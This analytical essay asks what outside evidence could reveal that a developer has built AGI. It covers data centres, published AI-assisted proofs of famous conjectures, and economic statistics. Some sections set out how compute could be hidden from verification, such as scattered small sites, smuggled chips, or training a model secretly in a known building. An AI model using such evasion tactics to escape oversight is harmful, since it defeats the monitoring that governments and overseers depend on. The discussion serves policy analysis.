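Huang wrote "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), which leaves unclear whether he meant GPUs or racks. PC Gamer added the words "server racks", but the same article quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) also reported the figure as chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) concluded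 that Huang almost certainly meant GPUs, housed in about 1,400 racks, though Nvidia had not confirmed this.

So the figure is probably a count of GPUs. It could instead be a count of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchips", which contain two GPUs each, so 100,000 of them would be 200,000 GPUs. Brockman's "more than 100,000" is compatible with either number.

A hundred thousand GPUs would need only about 200 MW. If OpenAI ran them for 90 days at 35% utilisation, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could have supported four such runs at once. The hardware claim is therefore quite believable, but it is very weak evidence for the AGI claim, which came from a company that sold the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February.

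### Why capacity does not reveal capability

A developer can't perform more operations than its chips allow. The limit depends on all the chips it owns or rents, because a single training run can be spread over several data centres. This limit can help rule out developers. If training an AGI turns out to need 10^27 FLOP, a company with a few thousand chips is very unlikely to have trained one.

Nobody knows how much computing AGI needs, and the amount falls as training methods improve. Suppose a capability takes 6 × 10^27 FLOP to produce today. If better methods halve the requirement every year, it will take 1.5 × 10^27 in two years. If they halve it every six months, it will take less than 4 × 10^26. Outsiders can't easily measure this improvement because developers keep their best methods secret.

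More computing doesn't always mean more capability, even within one company. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than its earlier GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute, so an outsider ranking the two by compute would probably have put them in the wrong order. A better harness can also improve a system's performance without new chips.

Images also don't show whether chips are being used for training, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run copies of an unreleased model that does research for its owner. Analysts can sometimes tell that a building is operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), about a Chinese data centre, looked for blurred colours where cooling fans were turning, water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside, but these signs don't depend on what the chips are calculating.

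Measuring electricity use would add only limited evidence. Epoch AI estimates that data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, so it is normal for one to draw less than its maximum. Thermal cameras on satellites may eventually show the heat from individual buildings. The Federation of American Scientists mentions one launched in March 2026 that can resolve details 3.5 metres across. It might show when a site became busier, but the site could simply have more customers.

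Finally, data centres are hard to interpret as evidence because companies commit to them long before knowing what the models trained there will be able to do. Epoch AI found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. A new data centre is therefore evidence of how much computing capacity its owner expected to need, and most large developers have expected to need a lot of it. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, according to an entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

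A developer's new record-breaking data centre is very weak evidence of AGI. If the chance of seeing one is 95% when the developer has AGI and 90% when it has only a strong unreleased model, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, which would raise a 10% probability of AGI to about 10.5%. The absence of any large computing capacity would be stronger evidence that a developer has not built AGI, because it would probably need such capacity to train one.

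### How hard is it to hide a data centre?

Epoch AI has to find a site before it can make estimates about it. It estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in places Epoch hasn't examined yet, or in sites under 100 MW, which are harder to find, so a site missing from the database isn't necessarily secret.

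Very large sites are hard to hide because their chips would overheat without enormous cooling equipment. But some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists warns that analysts may not be able to find even a huge data centre from images alone unless they know where to look. An owner who chose a generic building and avoided publicity would have a reasonable chance of going unnoticed for a while.

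Splitting the chips between sites would make them even harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart's main worry in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is that a well-resourced state could break an agreement by spreading a training run over many modest sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips in each. At 2.15 kW per chip, each site would need about 11 MW, a tenth of the size at which Epoch normally starts to track a data centre. Twenty such sites would hold as many chips as OpenAI reportedly used for Astra, though their owner would have to make them work together efficiently.

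Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are fewer places to watch. At Epoch's estimate of $26 billion in computing hardware per gigawatt, 100,000 modern chips with their servers and networking would cost over $5 billion. A buyer would have to hide that purchase from the manufacturer's other customers, from investors and from anyone who compares production with known sales. That would be difficult but not impossible, since the buyer could use intermediaries or smuggle the chips.

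*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is similarly cautious about images. It treats satellite images and other open sources as less robust supplements to six main methods, which use security features in the chips, devices attached to the chips, or people such as whistleblowers and spies. The paper divides the problem into checking what known data centres are doing and making sure that nobody is hiding others, or a large scattered collection of chips.

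Both works concern states that want to break an agreement. A company hiding an AGI has an easier task, because it doesn't need a secret data centre. It can train the model in a known building, alongside its ordinary work, and say nothing about the result. Outsiders who can see only the roof have much less information than inspectors, and Scher and Thiergart think even inspectors would find it difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption if the owner was trying to deceive them.

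### Could rivals deter a project they cannot observe?

Some proposals for international security depend on states knowing how close their rivals are to very powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI, because each can sabotage the others' projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A threatened state could begin with espionage, then turn to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its rival's data centres.

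Jason Ross Arnold objects that rivals could not observe when the threshold for acting had been crossed. Satellites can detect a missile launch because it is a distinct event, whereas an AI system may improve gradually inside a building whose exterior does not change. A state that waited for clear evidence might act too late. If it treated a very large data centre as the warning sign, it might attack one that was mostly serving customers, and the sign would appear often because size records are broken so frequently.

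The evidence from data centres supports Arnold on buildings and electricity. States could agree on a visible threshold, such as a maximum number of chips in one place, which would be easier to observe. But the limit would also restrict ordinary business, and a developer with more efficient methods could reach the dangerous capability without exceeding it.

The best reply to Arnold's objection is that states can use spies. The deterrence proposal begins with espionage for this reason, and an agent who reads a company's internal messages can learn far more than a satellite analyst. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence work among their six methods. They think a state may be able to do it without another's cooperation, but they call its effectiveness unclear. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI anyway, and if he is right, much of Arnold's objection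 no longer applies.

Espionage would not remove all the uncertainty, because a spy can learn only what the developer knows. If its own researchers mistook an AGI for just another good model, a rival that had stolen every document would probably make the same mistake. Deterrence could still work if states agreed to act on something the developer does measure, such as how much of its AI research the system carries out without help, and if they trusted the stolen measurements enough to risk a war over them.

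## What do published results show about the system that produced them?

A published result is evidence of what a developer's system has done, while a data centre shows how much computing the developer could do. Outsiders can sometimes fully check such a result without access to the system, and the clearest examples so far come from mathematics. In late 2026, OpenAI and an Anthropic mathematician announced solutions to two problems that had each carried a million-dollar prize since 2000.

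### Hard to find, easy to check

Suppose a company publishes the two prime numbers whose product is a particular 600-digit number. Anyone with a computer can check the answer instantly by multiplying them, but no publicly known method could find the primes in a reasonable time on existing machines. The company has therefore shown that it had some way of finding them, without revealing it. The result shows this only if someone else chose the 600-digit number, because otherwise the company could have started with the two primes and multiplied them.

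Famous open problems make convincing tests for the same reason. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, so nobody at an AI company could have designed it to suit a particular model. Many mathematicians have tried and failed to prove it, so a model's training data is also unlikely to contain the answer.

Some solutions are short enough to check by hand. In the summer of 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reported that the company's Fable model had found a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). The conjecture is that a certain kind of polynomial transformation can always be reversed. A counterexample is a list of polynomials, which a mathematician can check by calculating a determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

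Long proofs are much harder to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes how Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, a project that ran from 2003 to 2014. Mathematicians now mostly use Lean for this, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

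Even a perfect check of a published result shows only that the result is right. It doesn't show who did which part of the work, how many attempts failed, what the work cost, whether one system did it, or whether the ability extends to other tasks.

Failed attempts are easy to overlook because a checker lets the developer throw them away. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries is

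1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If a system produced one correct proof in 10,000 attempts and a program picked it out, that proof would be just as correct as one from a system that succeeds every time. A company can use such an unreliable system in mathematics, but not in employment law, where no program can pick out the one good piece of advice from 10,000.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Statement A is that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth in infinite space, and statement B is the same claim for a space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that a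 flow can break down in those two spaces, for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, Hindustan Times reported. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on the same approach with Alpöge, says OpenAI told him that its proof covered both statements C and D in Fefferman's description of the problem. A correct proof of either would meet the terms of that description, but it would not settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. This may be why the press disagreed about how much OpenAI had done. TechSpot wrote that an internal model had solved the problem, while ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* credited OpenAI with part of it. Williams (2026)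 reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's on 20 November.

Buckmaster's account of his talks with OpenAI shows how little outsiders can learn about human help from the result alone. He says OpenAI first told him that its model had simply received the problem statement. During the same call, he says, he learned that a team had been working on the problem and had started the model on easier ones. He says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had begun only days earlier, after hearing about his and Alpöge's progress. Buckmaster has not seen OpenAI's proof and says he does not know what the model did. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory",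 Hindustan Times reports.

The finished proof would look the same whether or not someone gave the model a hint, and even a small hint can matter a great deal. Buckmaster credits the basic idea of using an outside force to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and he says hardly anyone else was pursuing it. A one-sentence suggestion to try the forced version would therefore have removed much of the search. The proof is stronger evidence of the model's ability if the model chose that version without being told.

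The cost of the proof is also uncertain, but it was high. ENTER.CO cites reports of $15 million and 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. $15 million would pay a hundred mathematicians $150,000 each for a year. The working definition of AGI has no price limit, but a company that can spend $15 million on one famous problem can't spend that much on every legal brief or engineering report. The proof is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could do on the budget an ordinary job would justify.

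### The 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it said came from the same unreleased model. Other counts differ slightly. Williams counts 706 significant results, and Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, counts 719 manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

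The best-known result concerns the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs where it equals zero) lie on one vertical line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that they stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they could lie. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, described OpenAI's work on it as the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years, according to TechSpot.

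Publishing hundreds of results at once removes some of the doubts that a single proof leaves. A skilled team can guide a model through one famous problem but would struggle to do so for hundreds. If each paper had needed a month of a mathematician's time, the set would have taken 60 person-years. Unless OpenAI had a large team or had started long before, people can't have spent that long on most of them. The set is also evidence that the model could solve many different problems, although all of them were mathematical.

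The roughly 720 solutions OpenAI published don't show how often its model succeeds, because outsiders don't know how many problems it tried. The success rate would be about 72% if it tried 1,000 problems, but 0.7% if it tried 100,000. To estimate the rate, outsiders would need a list of problems that OpenAI had committed to before it started, including the ones the model failed to solve. They also have to take OpenAI's word that a single model produced all the solutions, because they can't run it themselves.

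### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his personal website saying he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. With the note he released about 175,000 Lean files containing 17 million lines of code, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. He did not publish a proof that people could read. A machine-written draft is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The note gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later said was a joke.

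The Riemann hypothesis matters because the zeros of the zeta function determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov built a function that vanishes many times at each solution he wanted to count. A function of limited complexity can vanish only so many times in total, which limits the number of solutions. His proof relies on calculus to show that the function vanishes repeatedly, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of calculus.

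*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length. According to the note, Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem. He says he guided Claude to the right analogous situation, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The substitute for calculus was a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude's contribution included the length of this chain, which is √X for a sum of length X, so a sum over a million numbers would need about a thousand transformations. Alpöge counts this among tens of steps that amazed him.

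Alpöge's account of who did what is fairly specific, but he does not yet understand the whole proof. In a footnote, he admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a press report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The comparison seems fair on Alpöge's account, though nobody has tested how Claude would do with a less skilled user.

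The proof may also draw on OpenAI's work. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov determinants and ends on 16 November with the generalised result. This suggests that he used OpenAI's result, in which case no single system did everything. It is also unclear which Claude model he used, since the announcement didn't specify a version, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* adds that the documents contain no procedure that a member of the public could repeat with a subscription.

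At least one earlier attempt failed. Anthropic had previously reported that Claude, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, could not do so but found a new result about the zeta function along the way. Claude wrote up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them, which Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman did. Companies usually disclose less than this about their failures, but the report still doesn't show how many other attempts failed.

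### What Lean checks and what people must check

A mathematician who uses Lean writes in a convenient shorthand, and a large program translates it into elementary logical steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step. The check doesn't depend on the translator, the author or the AI model being reliable, because the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Like any software, Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, since two versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

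Lean's kernel checks a proof against the theorem as written in the file, so a person has to check that the theorem is the famous one. The formal version of the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is one half. If an author restricted this to zeros below a certain height without saying so, Lean would still accept a valid proof of the weaker statement. An author could also add the hypothesis itself as an assumption and prove it in one line. To catch this, someone has to check the list of assumptions that Lean can produce for a theorem.

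Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The people behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered them in a joint statement on 21 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement of the hypothesis and its proof are both correct.

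| What could be wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| The code does not compile | Had dozens of people compile it, and they obtained the same proof file |
| The code proves a different statement | Compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement, using two independent tools |
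| The proof exploits a flaw in Lean | Ran it through several independent checkers |

The first of these checks is especially convincing because Alpöge did not write the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they never accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

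Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a public log of further checks. By 22 November, all 175,187 modules had compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate rebuild on a computer with no network connection had reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly. Two more runs of the official kernel were still in progress, according to ENTER.CO, although that kernel had already accepted each module separately. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of an error at approximately zero.

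The checks leave little reason to doubt that the proof is correct. They cover the generalised hypothesis only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, considers the proof exceedingly likely to be correct but says no human understands it yet. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of its methods.

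The size of the Lean files alone isn't evidence of discovery. Dozens of Claude agents had already written 13 million lines to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. They took eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard, who leads a human project with the same goal, compiled the code and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Translating a known proof on that scale is still impressive, but it's a different ability from finding a new one. The Riemann case required both, since there was no accepted proof to translate.

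### Attribution outside mathematics

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Another laboratory could test whether the enzymes behave as described, much as Lean checks a proof, but that test would not show how much Claude had added to what the Copenhagen group told it. "Helped discover" would be accurate whether the group already had the main idea and Claude put it into words, or Claude noticed something in the data that the group had missed for four years. To judge Claude's contribution, outsiders would need to see what the group shared with it, when they shared it, and what Claude produced in response.

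New results are easier to recognize in mathematics than in biology. If a company announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders would know that it had been unproved until then. Biology has fewer public lists of open problems, and a laboratory may know something for years before publishing it. A discovery that looks new to outsiders, and even to the AI company, may therefore already be known to the laboratory that first made it.

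In mathematics, too, it can be hard to tell whether a system's result drew on unpublished work. Buckmaster and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, while working on fluid equations. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him its model did not look up user data, but gave him no answer when he asked about training. He doesn't claim that OpenAI used the drafts, and nobody could tell from the finished proof whether it had.

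Some mathematicians now keep their ideas away from AI for this reason. Alessandro Masullo spent almost twelve years on a different approach to the Riemann hypothesis and released an unfinished draft on the same day as Alpöge. According to Brian Conrad, his former thesis adviser, Masullo avoided AI partly because a model might reproduce his ideas without credit. Conrad considers the draft credible and free of major gaps, but Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. If it holds up, a person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI, though it would have taken far longer than the six weeks Claude and Alpöge spent.

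### Does proving a famous conjecture show that AGI exists?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning sign. Mowshowitz quotes his argument that AI companies might previously have been solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that nobody can say this of the Riemann hypothesis. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI.

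The proof is a good answer to the suspicion that companies choose their problems after seeing what their models can solve. But calling it a warning sign doesn't show what it is a sign of. Even Yudkowsky isn't claiming that it amounts to AGI, since he compares it to a large stock of uranium enriched to 15%, well short of weapons grade. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, in which case a model might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

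Under the working definition, an AGI must be able to do nearly all non-physical professional work without human steering. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, steered the system at least until the last stage. Most professional work also has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which checks proofs mechanically. A hospital manager may wait years to learn whether a reorganisation was a good idea, and even then people will disagree about it.

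The proof weakens one reason for thinking that AGI must be far away, which is the belief that AI can only recombine familiar arguments. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. However, Williams notes that the proof is still too long and rough for mathematicians to judge how useful its new ideas are.

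The proof came much earlier than forecasters expected. Mowshowitz reports that the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Tao had suggested 2050. These forecasts badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, which is a good reason to expect faster progress than before. But the strength of the proof as evidence for AGI depends on how much more probable it was with AGI than without it, not on how much it surprised forecasters.

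Suppose an outsider thinks a developer with AGI would have had a 60% chance of helping to produce such a proof by now, and a developer with only a very strong mathematical model a 40% chance. The proof is then 1.5 times as likely if the developer has AGI, which raises a 10% probability of AGI to about 14%. If the outsider had instead put the chances at 3% and 2%, the proof would have been much more surprising, but the probability would still rise only to about 14%, because the ratio is the same.

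## Would AGI show up in economic data?

An AGI could do nearly all non-physical professional work, which accounts for a large part of employers' wage bills in rich countries. If enough employers used one, growth, productivity and employment should change. Those changes would reflect its ability across many kinds of work, whereas a mathematical proof shows what a system can do in one subject. AI developers also can't choose which economic statistics are published, as they can with their own results. The main problem with this evidence is delay, since the statistics could look ordinary for years after someone had built an AGI.

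### Judging AGI by its effects

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed an economic test for AGI in a 2025 podcast interview. According to Futurism's *Popping Balloons*, he dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent". He also suggested 5% growth after inflation for developed countries. They were growing at about 2% at the time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*.

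The world economy has never grown at 10% a year for long, so if it did, AGI would be one of the few plausible explanations. Slower growth would be much less informative. Annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%, so steam power would not have met Nadella's 10% benchmark, even though he described it as the kind of growth the Industrial Revolution brought.

The economist William Nordhaus designed a more detailed set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He asked whether advances in computing were about to make growth accelerate sharply and keep accelerating, which he calls a singularity. His answer depends mainly on how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is above one, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that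 its share of total income rises.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his simulations, in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year and the elasticity is 1.25. In a standard model of this kind, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to

(effective capital per worker)^((1.25 − 1) / 1.25) = (effective capital per worker)^0.2

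Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 0.5. If effective capital per worker rises tenfold, the ratio is multiplied by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, and capital's share rises only from 33% to 44%. At 10% a year, a tenfold rise takes 24 years, though investment in more capital would shorten this. An economy heading for a singularity could therefore look fairly normal for decades.

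Nordhaus derived six predictions from his model and compared them with American data. The table is based on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising, but would take about a century |
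| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its cost was falling only slowly |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take more than a century |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

According to Overcoming Bias, the data contradicted four of the six predictions. Nordhaus revised the paper in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021, so even the final version came out before ChatGPT. Its results are useful mainly as a baseline for later figures. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site aktiencheck.de. That rate is high for the United States, but one quarter of fast growth isn't an acceleration in Nordhaus's sense.

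His tests also set a different standard from the working definition of AGI. A system could match a competent professional without causing explosive growth, particularly if its owner could afford to run only a few thousand copies.

### How long could the effects take?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the economic effects of AGI could come decades after it is built. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could see at once that it had worked and whose use had immediate consequences. They expect AI to spread more like electricity, computing and the internet. Companies first have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws.

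Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the slowest parts of the economy to hold back the rest. Suppose a new medicine takes three years to design and seven to test on patients. An AGI that designed it in a day would only cut the total from ten years to about seven. They also argue that new findings aren't the bottleneck in science.

They conclude that people can decide only in retrospect whether a system was AGI, because its effects depend on what society does with it. For instance, an AI system can't outperform a medical researcher if nobody lets it run large experiments on people. This is a strong objection to OpenAI's definition, which refers to economically valuable work, but a weaker one to the working definition, which depends only on what the system can do.

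Their historical comparison may also exaggerate the delay. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, whereas an AGI could itself learn a company's procedures, write the software it needed and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI agents will replace workers so smoothly, but they were writing about OpenAI's o3, which lacked the ability to learn new skills from experience that the working definition of AGI requires. An AGI would probably spread faster than electricity did, although regulators, insurers and cautious managers would still take time to accept it.

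### What would a million AI workers do to GDP?

Suppose a company builds an AGI and, within a year, runs enough copies to do the work of one million people in the United States. The American workforce is about 160 million, so the AGI adds about 0.6% to the supply of labour. Output rises by less than that, because the new workers don't bring extra machines or buildings with them. The usual approximation multiplies the increase by labour's share of national income, here 65%:

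increase in output ≈ 0.65 × (1 million ÷ 160 million) ≈ 0.4%

An increase of that size would be very hard to detect. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the American GDP figures, typically revises its first estimate of a quarter's annual growth rate by about 0.6 percentage points within two months, and by more than a point in the long run. Averaging several quarters would reduce the error, but economists would still have to estimate how fast the economy would have grown without the AGI.

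Job figures wouldn't settle whether AGI had been built either. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that it had probably overcounted American jobs in March of that year by 911,000. If an AGI had put a million people out of work and none had found another job, the loss would have been only slightly larger than that error.

Some of the AGI's work might hardly appear in GDP. Statisticians generally value research that a company does for itself at what it costs. If the million AI workers were all improving the developer's next model, GDP would count their work at the cost of running them, however valuable their discoveries turned out to be.

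The effect would become visible if the number of AI workers grew quickly. The next table assumes that this number triples every year, that the economy would otherwise grow by 2%, and that the stock of machines and buildings does not adjust.

| Year | AI workers | Extra output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 3 million | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 9 million | 3.6% | 4.4% |
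| 4 | 27 million | 10.7% | 8.9% |

American growth is still below the 10% Nadella wanted for the whole world even in the fourth year, when there is one AI worker for every six people. Growth in the third year is about the same as the US rate recorded in the third quarter of 2026.

Data centre construction is one of the more ordinary explanations for that quarter, since it adds to GDP however well the AI models perform. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend roughly twice as much in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The increase alone is about 1.2% of a $31 trillion economy. Some of the money went abroad or on imported equipment, which GDP excludes, but if only a third of the increase counted, it would raise output as much as the million AI workers.

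### What did companies get from AI in 2026?

Data on individual companies can show whether AI is spreading before it affects the whole economy. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The Bureau asked the same question throughout, so a change in wording can't explain the rise. But this measure counts a firm where one person writes emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated half its work.

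In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of respondents said AI had affected their company's earnings before interest and tax, little changed from the year before. Over the same period, the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. Respondents were judging their own companies, and many probably can't separate AI's effect from other influences on earnings. Still, we would expect this pattern if companies had to spend on AI for some time before it paid off.

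MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

An AGI should be able to do much of the work between writing code and releasing a product, such as testing it and fixing the problems users report. The gap is therefore some evidence that the tools in this study were well short of AGI. The lack of extra downloads is weaker evidence, because people have limited time for new software no matter how good its author is.

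All these figures came out before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, so they can't be used to test Jensen Huang's claim that Astra is AGI. They also describe only AI that companies could already use, so an AGI that its developer had not released would not have affected them.

### What can interest rates show?

Bond prices might reveal AGI before output does, because they depend on what investors expect to happen. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise sharply if markets expected AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone. In both cases people would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract their money. Share prices are harder to interpret, because expectations of extinction would lower them while expectations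 of faster growth might raise them.

The simplest version of the argument is

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and δ is the annual risk of extinction. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and δ is 0, the real interest rate is 3%. An annual extinction risk of 5% would raise it to 8%. Growth of 30%, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, would instead raise it to 31%.

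The real interest rate on a 30-year bond depends on expected growth over all thirty years. If investors were certain of 2% growth for twenty years and 30% for the next ten, the rate would be about 12%. If they gave that future a 10% chance and otherwise expected ordinary growth, the rate would be only about 3.3%, because the bond's price is an average over both futures and nearly all its value comes from the ordinary one. Even a 50% chance would give a rate of only about 5%. Normal interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they can't show that investors have dismissed it.

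The argument also depends on growth raising interest rates. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where governments sell bonds that protect investors from inflation. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. Expected growth in those countries was never close to 30%. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing", since it can mean better products as well as more of the same ones. If people expect money to buy remarkable new treatments in 2045, they may want to save more, which would push rates down.

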